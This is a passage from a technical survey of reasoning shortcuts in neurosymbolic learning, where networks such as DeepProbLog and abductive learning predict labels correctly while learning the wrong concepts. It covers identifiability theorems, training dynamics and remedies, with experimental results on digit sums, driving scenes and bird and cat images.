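In 2023, Wang and colleagues proved a general form of the argument about equal digits. It applies when one network reads all k parts of the input and the rules are *k-unambiguous*, meaning that putting the same value in all k places gives a different label for each value. When the error rate on labels is small, the error rate on concepts is then at most a constant times the k-th root of the error rate on labels. With two digits, the network could therefore misread roughly 10% of digits even if only 1% of the sums are wrong.

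The parity of two bits fails this test because 0 and 0 have the same parity as 1 and 1, so the network can swap the two values without changing the label. The parity of three bits passes. But a task that passes can still have shortcuts if the data lack the combinations in which all values are equal. The 0-to-4 example uses ordinary addition, which passes, and still has two shortcuts.

The survey describes related conditions from other groups, including Yang and colleagues (2024), who count how many assignments a label rules out on average. If any label leaves more than one assignment possible, and the network can represent any mapping from inputs to concepts, the concepts can be arbitrarily bad while the labels are perfect. Requiring every label to leave only one assignment is very strict. When all pairs of digits are equally common, a sum rules out an average of 93.3 of the 100 pairs, short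 of the 99 needed to leave only one. Yet a network that processes one digit image at a time has no shortcuts on this task.

He and Li (2025) show that a task is learnable if and only if a system of constraints has a single solution. Takemura and colleagues (2026) give a simpler test that checks whether exchanging two concept values turns one valid reading into another. A task without shortcuts always passes this test, but so do some tasks with shortcuts. The 0-to-4 example is one of these, because exchanging two values never turns one row of the table into another.

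The counting formula covers only readings without uncertainty. In a probabilistic system, any weighted mixture of two readings that fit also has maximal likelihood, so two such readings can produce infinitely many more. DeepProbLog cannot represent all of these mixtures, because it treats the concepts as independent. If it gave equal weight to the first two rows of the table, it would read a 2 as 2 or 3 with equal probability, and do the same for a 3. Half the probability would then go to 2 + 2 and 3 + 3, which do not make 5.

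Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can still be enough to count the readings in which the network is certain. If none of these is a shortcut, every model with maximal likelihood has the right concepts. Besides the assumptions behind the formula, the theorem requires that splitting probability between two assignments with different labels make the system less sure of its label. DeepProbLog meets this requirement. For example, if the network splits its probability equally between 0 + 1 and 0 + 2, DeepProbLog gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of only one half each.

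### Why abductive learning has the same shortcuts

Reasoning shortcuts do not depend on how DeepProbLog calculates. Marconato and colleagues compare it with two other systems. The *semantic loss* trains an ordinary classifier with an added penalty for concepts that conflict with the label. *Logic tensor networks* replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The three systems treat uncertain concepts differently, but they all agree with ordinary logic when the network is certain of its concepts. If concepts predicted with certainty fit the labels in one system, they therefore fit them in the others.

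The survey extends the argument to abductive learning. ABL finds the compatible assignment closest to the network's output and trains the network on it. Suppose an ABL network has learned the mapping in the second row of the table. Given images of a 2 and a 3 labelled 5, it outputs 3 and 2, which already sum to 5. The closest compatible assignment is the output itself, so ABL changes nothing and trains the network on its own mistakes. ABL's objective is met because every training example is consistent with the rules. Soft labels would not help, because all the weight would go to the pair 3 and 2.

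The 2023 experiments did not include ABL, so the conclusion about ABL rests on this argument. But the argument is hard to reject, because it assumes only ABL's basic procedure of revising symbols until they fit.

### Shortcuts when the rules are learned too

Rules that a system learns can make up for wrong concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues study models that learn both concepts and rules. Training does not specify what the concepts mean, so a consistent change of names should not count as an error. They say that a model has the *intended semantics* if its concepts match the true ones up to reordering and one-to-one renaming, and its rules undo these changes before applying the true rules. They call any other solution with maximal likelihood a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

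This definition covers the earlier case, in which an ABL network swaps 0 and 1 and the system learns xnor instead of xor. The learned rules exactly undo the swap, so the answers are also correct for all new equations.

Their example of a true joint shortcut uses the parity task, with training pairs that are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. The model can reduce each digit to 0 for even and 1 for odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct labels for the three kinds of pair, which are 0, 0 and 1. For a 4 followed by a 7, a kind of pair not seen in training, it gives −1, which is wrong. Both the concepts and the rule are simpler than the true ones. In the experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues, the learned rules also tended to be much simpler than the correct ones.

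They count joint shortcuts by taking every combination of a reading and a set of rules that fits the training data, then subtracting those with the intended semantics. If none remain, maximum likelihood identifies the concepts and the rules together, up to renaming, under assumptions like those for fixed rules. This condition is hard to meet, because each additional set of possible rules is another way for wrong concepts to fit the data. In their experiments, joint shortcuts were common, and remedies that help when the rules are fixed often failed.

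### Label accuracy beside concept accuracy

Marconato and colleagues made the clearest measurements in 2023, in experiments where the digit networks read each image separately. One task uses only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits and never adds an even digit to an odd one. The even pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and the odd pairs are 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9, each in both orders.

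The paper counts 7 × 7 = 49 readings that fit these sums, but solving the equations gives 6 × 6 = 36. In one of them, the network swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8, and 4 with 9. The system then reads a 4 and an 8 as a 9 and a 3, and still derives the correct sum, 12.

Two smaller tasks use only the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3, labelled with either their sums or their products. The sums allow one shortcut, in which the network reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. With the products, the network can read the 2 as any digit, because 0 times anything is 0.

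The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | System | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd digits | DeepProbLog | 85.1 ± 4.6 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Even and odd digits | Semantic loss | 99.3 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |
| Even and odd digits | Logic tensor networks | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| Three sums | DeepProbLog | 68.1 ± 6.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Three sums | Semantic loss | 99.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
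| Three sums | Logic tensor networks | 67.4 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Three products | DeepProbLog | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 37.6 ± 0.2 |
| Three products | Semantic loss | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 76.1 ± 11.7 |
| Three products | Logic tensor networks | 98.1 ± 0.5 | 78.1 ± 0.4 |

On the even and odd digits, the network trained with the semantic loss predicts almost every sum correctly but misclassifies almost all the digits. A user who saw only the sum score would have no reason for concern. The digit scores are so low because every reading that shifts both groups of digits assigns the wrong value to each digit.

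On the sums, DeepProbLog's label scores of 85.1 and 68.1 are well below the maximum, so those runs do not strictly meet the definition of a shortcut. Training that got stuck may be part of the problem. On the products, its labels are perfect but its concepts are poor, as the theory predicts.

These tasks were built to allow shortcuts. A more realistic test uses BDD-OIA, a collection of frames from videos of real driving, with about 16,000 frames for training. The system has to use 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether there is an obstacle, to predict which of four actions are possible: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. For just the rules about moving forward and stopping, Marconato and colleagues count 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ readings that fit, a number with 692 digits.

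| System | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, trained on actions | 71.4 ± 0.1 | 39.4 ± 6.2 |
| Concept network trained on concept labels, then combined with the rules | 64.8 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 0.1 |

The concepts are hard to recognise even with labels, so DeepProbLog's 39.4 should be compared with about 60 rather than 100, which is still a large gap. DeepProbLog predicts the actions better than the network with the better concepts, so choosing a model by its action score would favour the worse concepts. For some actions, DeepProbLog predicts the same concepts for all the training frames, whatever they show.

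### Pedestrians and red lights

The standard illustration of what this does to an explanation is a simplified version of the driving task, with two rules:

```
stop :- pedestrian.
stop :- red_light.
```

Suppose the network reports a red light whenever the image shows a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. The car still stops exactly when it should. Training data with every combination of pedestrians and red lights would not reveal the mistake, because either concept is enough to make the car stop. Three of the four combinations lead to stopping, and the network can report any of these three in place of each one without changing the car's decision, so the rules allow 3³ = 27 ways of assigning concepts to images.

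If the car stops when someone walks into the road and a passenger asks why, the system gives the proof "there is a red light, so stop". Stopping is correct and so is the rule, but there is no red light. The survey calls this explanation misleading because it does not reflect the image at all.

A more detailed explanation would not correct the error, because the query probability is 1 and the posterior over assignments puts all its weight on the wrong concepts. A passenger can see the error by looking at the road, since everyone knows what a pedestrian looks like. When only a specialist can recognise the concepts, the people who most need the explanation may be the least able to check it.

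Correcting concepts by hand also becomes unreliable. In the second row of the 0-to-4 table, the system reads a 2 and a 3 as a 3 and a 2. A user who notices that the first image shows a 2 and corrects only that digit makes the explanation more accurate but changes the sum from 5, which was correct, to 4.

The same concepts can be dangerous under new rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the trained network into an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance drives on. This accident is hypothetical, and the measured driving results show only that the concepts were poor. But reusing concepts is one of the main reasons for learning them separately from the rules. The quality of the concepts also matters for formal checks, because a proof that the car "always stops for pedestrians"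 depends on what the network's `pedestrian` concept actually detects.

### When right labels may be enough

In their survey, Marconato and colleagues write that shortcuts are not an issue if a user only wants accurate predictions that obey the rules. The labels can be just as accurate as with the right concepts, and DeepProbLog and ABL still derive every answer from the rules. For example, a sorting machine that adds up digits correctly does its job even if its internal names for the digits are wrong.

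This is a reasonable defence as long as the rules and the kinds of input stay the same, but it can fail after a small change. In the 0-to-4 system, the digits and the rule of addition are familiar, and only the pair 3 and 4 is new. Accepting the defence also means giving up the claim that the proof explains the prediction. Someone who accepts the system for its accuracy has about the same grounds for trust as with a plain neural network, plus the assurance that the answer follows from some set of concepts.

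Many tasks have few compatible assignments of concepts, or enough different labels to determine them. Ordinary digit addition with one shared network has no shortcuts, so if the sums are accurate, a user has good reason to believe the digits. A user can check for shortcuts before training by counting the compatible assignments.

The formula is difficult to apply in practice because the user must know which combinations of concepts occur in the training data. In the 0-to-4 example, the user would have to know that no image pair shows two 2s. This cannot always be worked out from the labels, since a sum of 4 could come from 2 + 2, 0 + 4 or 1 + 3. Without concept labels, the user might have to look at the images.

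## How training settles on one of several compatible assignments

Counting the readings that fit a training set shows whether a network could learn the wrong concepts, but not which reading it will learn. In DeepProbLog's coin task, four solutions fit the labels equally well, and different runs ended at different ones. Most of these systems can't represent uncertainty between equally supported readings and report it to the user, because they predict each concept independently of the others given the input.

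### Why independent predictions cannot stay undecided

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem using pairs of images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The label is their parity (1 if the digits differ, 0 if they match), which stays the same if a network swaps 0 and 1. For a pair labelled 1, the compatible assignments are (0,1) and (1,0), and a model that reflected the evidence would give each a probability of 0.5.

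Let h₁ and h₂ be the probabilities that the first and second image show a 1. Under independence, the query probability for the label 1 is

P = h₁(1 − h₂) + (1 − h₁)h₂

An even split between (0,1) and (1,0) requires h₁ = h₂ = 0.5. But multiplying these probabilities gives 0.25 to each of the four combinations, including (0,0) and (1,1), which break the rule, so P is only 0.5. To reach P = 1, both h₁h₂ and (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) must be zero. This happens only at h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and at h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1, so the model has to put all its probability on one assignment.

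Training also magnifies any small initial preference. If h₁ is 0.6 and h₂ is 0.4, the compatible assignments have probabilities of 0.36 and 0.16, which are 0.69 and 0.31 of their total. The soft label for the first image is therefore 0.69, higher than the network's own 0.6. If the network matched its soft labels exactly in every round, h₁ would rise from 0.6 to 0.69, 0.84, 0.96 and then 0.998 without any new evidence.

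Van Krieken and colleagues trained 20 networks on this task. All 20 learned to predict the labels, but 11 had swapped the digits, close to the 10 expected if both assignments were equally likely.

In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove the general result that independent predictions reach a query probability of 1 exactly when the concepts predicted with certainty are enough to satisfy the rule. Their example is a traffic light that can't be red and green at once. The query probability is 1 − p(red) × p(green), so it reaches 1 only if the model is certain that one particular light is off. In digit addition, the model has to be certain of both digits. To move from one compatible pair to another, it has to pass through predictions that fit the label less well.

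A system could show a user the posterior over assignments given the label, which at h₁ = h₂ = 0.5 gives 0.5 to each compatible pair. But Van Krieken and colleagues argue that training removes this uncertainty. Training pushes P towards 1, and once P is 1, conditioning on the label changes nothing.

### The case for keeping independence

A model that can represent any dependence between concepts needs a probability for every combination of them. The driving task, with 21 yes-or-no concepts, would need 2²¹ = 2,097,152 probabilities per image instead of the 21 needed under independence. Van Krieken and colleagues write that independence makes the reasoning tractable. This is slightly overstated, because Maene and colleagues' hardness results apply even to independent facts, but dropping the assumption generally makes the calculation harder.

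Dropping the independence assumption isn't enough to keep a model uncertain. In the 2024 traffic-light experiment, unrestricted distributions trained on the likelihood still tended to end near certainty. An entropy bonus spread them out, but the result depended on its weight. At a weight of 0.01, the solutions covered the allowed range almost evenly, and at 0.1 they all moved close to the uniform distribution. Van Krieken and colleagues expect the weight to be extremely difficult to tune in practice.

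For the two-digit task, the 2025 paper used a network with one output for each of the four combinations of digits and trained it to match an even distribution over the compatible ones. The network learned the labels and gave (0,1) and (1,0) a probability of 0.5 each when the digits differed. An independent network trained with the same loss learned nothing.

Faronius and Dos Martires objected in 2025 that the original analysis did not reflect typical tasks. When an image fully determines its concepts, the correct answer is certain, so independent predictions can represent it. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that a model that can represent the right answer may still fail to learn it, and that the test problem behind the objection had no reasoning shortcuts. They add that some inputs leave the concepts uncertain, as when something blocks part of a car's view.

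A different defence appears in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), which treats independence as a modelling choice. DeepProbLog's rules can make concepts depend on a shared cause, as the two neighbours' calls depend on the alarm. For the two-digit task, a programmer could add an uncertain fact that swaps the digits:

```
0.5::swap.
digit(Image,D) :- \+swap, seen(Image,D).
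digit(Image,D) :- swap, seen(Image,E), D is 1-E.
```

Here `seen` is the neural predicate. If it outputs 0 and 1 with certainty, the program assigns 0.5 to (0,1) and 0.5 to (1,0), and the query probability is 1. Van Krieken and colleagues agree that extra facts can express such dependence, but point out that the usual benchmarks come with fixed programs that lack these facts. The programmer would also have to know about the possible swap beforehand. The criticism therefore applies to most systems as people train them, though not to everything DeepProbLog's language can express.

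### The quantity that every training step raises

Independence explains why a network ends up certain, but not which assignment it becomes certain of. Gao and Jiang study this question in a simplified form of abductive learning with yes-or-no concepts and soft labels. A pretrained network turns each image into a fixed list of features, and training adjusts only a single linear layer on top. Each image i has a score yᵢ, and σ(yᵢ) = 1/(1 + exp(−yᵢ)) is the probability that the model gives to its true label. (The true labels serve only for the analysis, and training does not use them.)

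A training step has three parts.

1. The system computes the probability of every assignment compatible with the whole training set. The total, E, is the query probability for all the labels together, which Gao and Jiang call legal evidence.
2. It computes a soft label pᵢ for each image from the posterior over assignments, as A³BL does.
3. It changes all the scores at once: y ← y + ηKR, where Rᵢ = 2[pᵢ − σ(yᵢ)].

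Here η is the step size, and the matrix K describes how far a correction to one image's scores also moves the scores of the others. In ordinary gradient descent, K contains the inner products of the images' features, so the scores of similar images move together. An optimiser that rescales its steps gives a different K.

The vector R is the gradient of 2 log E, so if K is positive definite and the steps are small enough, E rises at every step until R is zero. K affects the path that training takes, but not which predictions are stationary or the value of E at each of them.

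### Which assignments attract a network

Gao and Jiang prove that an assignment attracts all sufficiently close states if and only if every other compatible assignment differs from it in at least two labels.

In the two-digit task, if the network gives the correct digit in each image a probability of 0.99, the correct assignment has probability 0.9801 and the swapped one 0.0001. Almost all the remaining probability is on combinations that break the rule. Conditioning on the rule rules these out, which raises the soft label for each correct digit to 0.9999. By the same arithmetic, training makes a network that has swapped the digits more certain of the swap.

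When the choice is between two compatible assignments that differ in only one label, training doesn't favor either. In the driving example from Marconato and colleagues, if the network is certain of a red light, the label "stop" fits whether or not there is a pedestrian. The soft label for the pedestrian then equals the network's current prediction, so the network gets no training signal for that concept.

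At temperature τ, training moves nearby predictions towards an assignment if every other compatible assignment differs from it in more than τ labels. A³BL's published setting is τ = 0.3, so a difference of one label is enough. A prediction of 0.6 for the pedestrian would receive a soft label of 0.79, and training would make the network more certain about the pedestrian, although neither the rules nor the example's label determines whether there is one.

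### Different endings from the same start

When training can converge to any of several assignments, the one it reaches depends on the path it takes. Gao and Jiang construct an example with four images in two pairs. The compatible assignments are the correct one, one with both labels in the first pair reversed, and one with both labels in the second pair reversed. The network initially gives every true label a probability of 0.31, which makes the posterior probability 0.09 for the correct assignment and 0.45 for each of the others. Every true label then gets a soft label of about 0.55, which is higher than 0.31, so all four predictions start moving toward the true labels.

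If both pairs move at the same speed, the network learns all four labels correctly. If the first pair instead moves at one sixth of that speed, the second pair passes 0.5 first, and the assignment that reverses the second pair loses its weight. That leaves mainly the correct assignment and the one that reverses the first pair, and the network's predictions for the first pair still favour the reversal. The soft labels then switch to favouring it too, and training makes the wrong labels certain. Gao and Jiang prove that this can happen with any number of pairs, and that small changes to the starting predictions don't prevent it. The matrices K in the proof all have the same eigenvalues, and therefore the same set of speeds. They differ only in which combination of predictions moves slowly.

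They tested the effect on photographs of birds and cats from CIFAR-10. Each training set had 24 images in six groups of four, and the only labels were the number of cats in each group: 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3. These counts allow (4 × 6 × 4)² = 9,216 assignments of "bird" or "cat" to the images, and any two assignments differ on at least two images. Swapping all the birds and cats in the correct assignment would violate the counts, because a group with one cat would then have three.

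The 96 runs covered six training sets, with four random starts per set and four matrices K per start. All 96 fitted every count with high confidence, but 93 mislabelled at least one training image. The four matrices led to four different assignments from every start. Runs with the same images and start disagreed on a median of 10 of the 24 labels, and two compatible assignments drawn at random would also differ on 10 on average. The image features helped somewhat, since three runs got every label right, whereas random choice would do so about once in 9,216 attempts.

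The differences also appeared on new images. Accuracy in telling birds from cats differed by a median of 11.2 percentage points between paired runs, and accuracy on counts by 5.0 points. Gao and Jiang designed the matrices to have different slow directions, so these runs show how large K's effect can be but not its typical size.

### Why a query probability above one half locks the labels in

Once E exceeds 1/2, the network's labels can no longer change, provided that any two compatible assignments differ in at least two labels. To change a label, its probability has to pass through 0.5. Let A be the probability that the other labels complete a compatible assignment when this label has one value, and B the probability when it has the other value. No set of other labels can do both, because the two resulting assignments would differ in only one place. Hence A + B ≤ 1, and at the crossing

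E = 0.5A + 0.5B ≤ 0.5

Since training never lowers E, a network with E above one half can't return to the crossing. Gao and Jiang prove that this holds even if K changes at every step, provided K and the step size stay within certain limits. They also show that no lower threshold guarantees this in general. The guarantee applies whether the labels are right or wrong.

A high posterior share does not give the same guarantee. In one of their examples with six concepts, the leading assignment has a posterior share of 0.90, but E is only 0.04 and two choices of K still lead to different assignments.

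In the bird and cat experiment, all 96 runs crossed the threshold, after a median of 65% of the updates they needed to fit the counts. At each crossing, Gao and Jiang started three continuations designed to disturb the labels, including one with a matrix K that had led to a different assignment when used from the original start. None of the 288 continuations changed any label, so the errors in the 93 runs became permanent under the allowed updates. The theorem already guarantees this, so the experiment mainly confirms that the calculations behave as predicted.

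E is a strict measure because it covers the whole training set. For E to reach 1/2, the geometric mean of the groups' query probabilities must be about 0.89 with six groups and about 0.997 with 256. Labels can become fixed in practice before E reaches 1/2.

### Reversed labels when only the true ones fit

Gao and Jiang show that training can fail to find the true labels even when no others fit. They used 256 images, half of birds and half of cats, and labelled pairs of images with the number of cats in each pair. Each image appeared in one pair with another image of the same animal, giving a count of 0 or 2, and in eight mixed pairs with a count of 1. A count of 0 or 2 determines both labels in the pair, so only the true labels fit all the counts.

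The trouble is that the system computes a separate posterior for each pair. A mixed pair is compatible with both orders, and if the network leans towards the wrong order, the soft labels strengthen the error. The same-kind pairs push the other way. Suppose the network gives every true label the same probability v. With weight ρ on the mixed pairs and 1 − ρ on the same-kind pairs, the average loss is

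L(v) = −2(1 − ρ) log v − ρ log[v² + (1 − v)²]

The loss is zero only at v = 1. But if ρ is greater than 2√2 − 2, or about 0.828, there is a second minimum at

v = [2 − ρ − √(ρ² + 4ρ − 4)] / 4

At ρ = 0.98 this is about 0.02, so the network is nearly certain of the wrong label for every image.

The experiment ran each setting from 96 random starts. At ρ = 0.90, all 96 runs recovered every label. At ρ = 0.98, 71 did, and the other 25 ended with every label reversed. The formula may explain why the weighting matters so much. Changing the minus sign before the root to a plus gives the value of v that separates the two outcomes when all images share the same v. This threshold is 0.44 at ρ = 0.90 and 0.49 at ρ = 0.98, so at 0.98 even an almost undecided network can fall on the wrong side of it.

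The weight of 0.98 is extreme because it makes each mixed pair count about six times as much as a same-kind pair. But the trap also exists at equal weights if every image belongs to five or more mixed pairs. Gao and Jiang prove that with four or fewer, training recovers the true labels from any starting point.

Unlike a reasoning shortcut, this failure produces visible errors on the training labels, because the reversed network gets all 128 same-kind counts wrong. It still gets the 1,024 mixed counts right, so someone who checked only overall accuracy would see 89%. DeepProbLog also averages its loss over separate queries, so it does not prevent this failure. A joint posterior over all the pairs would leave only the true assignment, but it would require much more computation.

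### Whole networks trained with SGD and Adam

The theorems assume fixed features, yes-or-no concepts, exact posteriors and updates that use the whole training set at once. Gao and Jiang extend a few results to allow small errors in the posterior, and they extend the argument about crossing one half to concepts with more than two values. They disclose that generative AI tools helped them formulate claims and develop proofs, and that they reviewed the output, so the proofs would benefit from an independent check.

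Their last experiment dropped the fixed features and the full-set updates. They trained entire image networks on 1,024 bird and cat photographs in 256 groups of four, each again labelled only with its number of cats. From each of 32 starting networks, they trained two copies on the same batches, one with SGD (gradient descent on small batches) and one with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

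Adam fitted all 256 counts in every run, and SGD did so in 28. In all 28, the two settled on different assignments, disagreeing on a median of 90 of the 1,024 labels. Two compatible assignments drawn at random would be expected to disagree on 400 or more, so the images constrained the labels much better here than in the small experiment. On new photographs, the two copies differed by a median of 4.1 percentage points in recognising birds and cats and 7.5 points in counting cats.

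Gao and Jiang also trained reference networks on the true label of every image. For the 60 networks that fitted all the counts, they compared the share of mislabelled training images with the loss of accuracy on new images relative to the reference. The correlation was 0.97, and each additional percentage point of mislabelled images went with a loss of about one percentage point of accuracy.

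## Ways to obtain the intended concepts, and how well they work

More examples of the same kind don't help a system that has learned a reasoning shortcut. It needs other information, such as labels for a few concepts, or a training method that favours some readings over others. The task that never adds an even digit to an odd one is a good place to compare remedies, because its readings are easy to list. If a network processes each image separately, every reading that fits the training sums has this form:

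| True digit | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read as | a | 2+a | 4+a | 6−a | 8−a | 1+b | 3+b | 5−b | 7−b | 9−b |

Here a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 5, giving the 36 readings counted earlier, of which only a = b = 0 is correct.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tried several remedies on this task. The table shows each remedy's concept F1 score, in percent, and the number of readings it leaves in theory.

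| Remedy | Readings left | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 2 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy term | 2 | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 2 | 9 | 1 | 61 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1 | 1 | 46 | 10 |
| Entropy and labels | 1 | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| All three | 1 | 98 | 35 | 95 |
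| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 1 | 96 | 98 | 95 |

The theory predicts the scores poorly. A remedy can rule out nearly every wrong reading and still fail, because training doesn't necessarily find the readings that remain.

### Remedies that need no concept labels

*Reconstruction* adds a second network, a decoder, that redraws the input from the predicted concepts. If the system reads both a 0 and a 6 as a 3, the decoder can't distinguish them, and the loss goes up. This rules out readings that merge digits. Only two of the 36 readings keep all ten digits distinct: the correct one and the one with a = b = 5, which swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on. The swap doesn't increase the loss, because the decoder can learn to draw a 5 whenever the network outputs "0".

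The decoder makes the model larger and harder to train. Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical for driving scenes, where the model would have to separate a pedestrian from the background before redrawing it. *Contrastive learning* is easier to add. It trains the network to give the same concepts to altered copies of one image and different concepts to different images, which also discourages merging concepts. The alterations must preserve the image's meaning, and rotating a digit too far may change it.

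The entropy term that DeepProbLog introduced also penalises merging digits but not exchanging them, so it leaves the same two readings. Yet DeepProbLog with this term got 99% of the sums right but only 1% of the digits, and it output only three of the ten digits. Two of the 36 readings use only three digits, one 2, 4 and 6 and the other 3, 5 and 7, and both misread every digit.

The entropy term should have penalised such readings, but its weight was only 1. In DeepProbLog's own task with three images, all runs succeeded only when the weight reached 8. Andolfi and Giunchiglia used a weight of 10 with logic tensor networks, and the concept score rose to 55%. The weights may not be comparable between systems, and a user without concept labels has no obvious way to tell whether a weight is high enough.

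*Smoothing* keeps the network from becoming certain of any concept. This excludes shortcuts in which the network is certain, but a system that mixes two compatible assignments can still predict the label perfectly.

Processing each object separately removed every shortcut in the 2023 experiments with complete data. It also reduces the number of examples needed, since the same network can process every object. The difficulty is finding the objects. The two digits in a pair come as separate images, but a street scene needs bounding boxes or an object detector, and the detector's mistakes become part of the training data.

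Even combined, these remedies cannot work for every task. For example, if 0s and 1s are equally common in the two-digit parity task, we can swap the two outputs of a network that reads them correctly. The predicted labels are still correct, a decoder can redraw the images equally well, the outputs are just as evenly spread, and the network still processes each image separately. Both networks have exactly the same loss, so nothing in training favours the correct one. A single image labelled with its digit would be enough to distinguish them. Marconato and colleagues describe effective mitigation without extensive annotation as an open problem.

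### More tasks and richer rules

Training on several tasks at once can settle what the concepts mean if the tasks share them. In the earlier example with the digits 0 to 4, two wrong readings fit all the sums. Adding the products as a second set of labels rules out both, because one reading changes 2 × 4 = 8 to 3 × 3 = 9 and the other changes 2 × 3 = 6 to 4 × 1 = 4.

Whether an extra task removes shortcuts depends on the task. Marconato and colleagues consider training data with only 3 + 2 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9. With a second label for whether the first digit is larger, the system can still read these pairs as 4 + 1 and 3 + 6. They recommend using the product as the second label instead, and write that this leaves only the correct reading. But swapping 2 with 3 and 4 with 5 changes neither the sums nor the products, so these two pairs would need the comparison as well. Each extra task also needs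 its own labels, and a natural task that removes all the shortcuts may be hard to find.

Adding rules to the program can help the network learn the intended concepts without extra labels. In the driving example, a programmer could add the rule that a red and a green light can't be on together. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian would then break the rule if someone crossed in front of a green light. This works only if the training data contain such scenes, and it requires an expert who can see which rule is missing. For addition, any extra rule would change what addition means. The survey by Marconato and colleagues lists no evaluation of this remedy on any of its benchmark tasks.

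How a system applies the rules may also affect whether it learns the intended concepts. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints in a single matrix that works with gradient descent. They conclude that how the rules are connected to the network plays a critical role in reducing shortcuts. A better connection can help training avoid unintended concepts, but it can't add information that the labels and rules don't contain.

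### Labels for some of the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label concepts and add a loss for each labelled concept the system gets wrong. In the task with even and odd digits, labelling the 4s forces a to be 0 and labelling the 9s forces b to be 0, so labels for these two digits determine all ten.

With these labels, DeepProbLog still scored only 1% on the digits. It also got only 75% of the sums right, so training had got stuck before it fitted the data. Adding the entropy term raised the digit score to 96%. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's results, the entropy term and labels are enough to match their own method for DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks, although they write that all three older remedies are needed. No combination of the older remedies worked for the semantic loss.

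Labelling every 4 and 9 takes about 3,360 labels if all 16 kinds of pair are equally common among the 6,720 training pairs. The worst case is far more demanding when a network processes all the objects together. The network can fit the labelled combinations and misclassify the others, so ruling out every shortcut may require labels for every possible combination of concepts.

Large pretrained models could supply the labels, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models can get even basic concepts wrong and would add noise to training.

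### One labelled image per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia designed their method for very few labels. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The *prototype* of a concept is the average embedding of its labelled images. For a new image, the system measures the squared distance d from the image's embedding to each prototype and computes

P(concept c) = exp(−d_c) / Σ exp(−d_c′), over every competing concept c′

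With three concepts at squared distances of 1, 2 and 5, the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. DeepProbLog can use these probabilities like any other network outputs, and training on the final labels is unchanged. When a concept has several labelled images, training also includes classifying some of those images by their distance from the prototypes.

The method probably works because the prototype for 4 always stays at the average of the labelled 4s, whereas an ordinary last layer can change its weights freely. With one labelled image, that image is at distance zero from its own prototype, so training can't easily turn the output "4" into something else. The paper credits the method's success to updates that take account of how similar an image is to each prototype, but that can't be the whole reason, because an ordinary last layer has updates of the same form. Squared distance expands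 as |z − c|² = |z|² − 2z·c + |c|², where z is the embedding and c the prototype, and |z|² cancels in the softmax, leaving an ordinary last layer with weights 2c.

Labelling one image of a 4 determines which concept that image represents, but the network could still place other 4s near the wrong prototype. The paper's theorem therefore assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. Under this assumption, one label per concept leaves no more shortcuts than labelling every image of that concept.

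The experiments use three tasks from rsbench, a benchmark suite for reasoning shortcuts that Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024. The first is the task with even and odd digits. The second is Kand-Logic, in which each example has three pictures with three coloured shapes each, and the label is whether the pictures share a pattern, such as each having three shapes of the same colour. The third is BDD-OIA, the driving task with 21 concepts.

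Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 10 digit images, 9 shapes (one for each combination of shape and colour) and 126 driving frames. The pretrained networks first learned from the same examples, plus more than 150 altered copies in the digit and shape tasks. The table gives concept F1 scores in percent over ten runs.

| Task | System | No concept labels | Pretrained | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
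| Even and odd digits | DeepProbLog | 4 ± 5 | 55 ± 28 | 96 ± 4 |
| Even and odd digits | Semantic loss | 4 ± 4 | 42 ± 28 | 98 ± 1 |
| Even and odd digits | Logic tensor networks | 5 ± 4 | 39 ± 25 | 95 ± 3 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 25 ± 6 | 91 ± 4 | 94 ± 0 |
| Kand-Logic | Semantic loss | 20 ± 4 | 90 ± 1 | 92 ± 2 |
| Kand-Logic | Logic tensor networks | 22 ± 6 | 90 ± 1 | 90 ± 1 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 8 ± 13 | 5 ± 13 | 16 ± 15 |

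On the digits, the improvement is very large and consistent across runs. Pretraining alone is unreliable because later training on the sums can undo it. Continuing to train on the labelled images alongside the sums raised DeepProbLog's average to 81%, but with a spread of 26 points, so some runs still failed.

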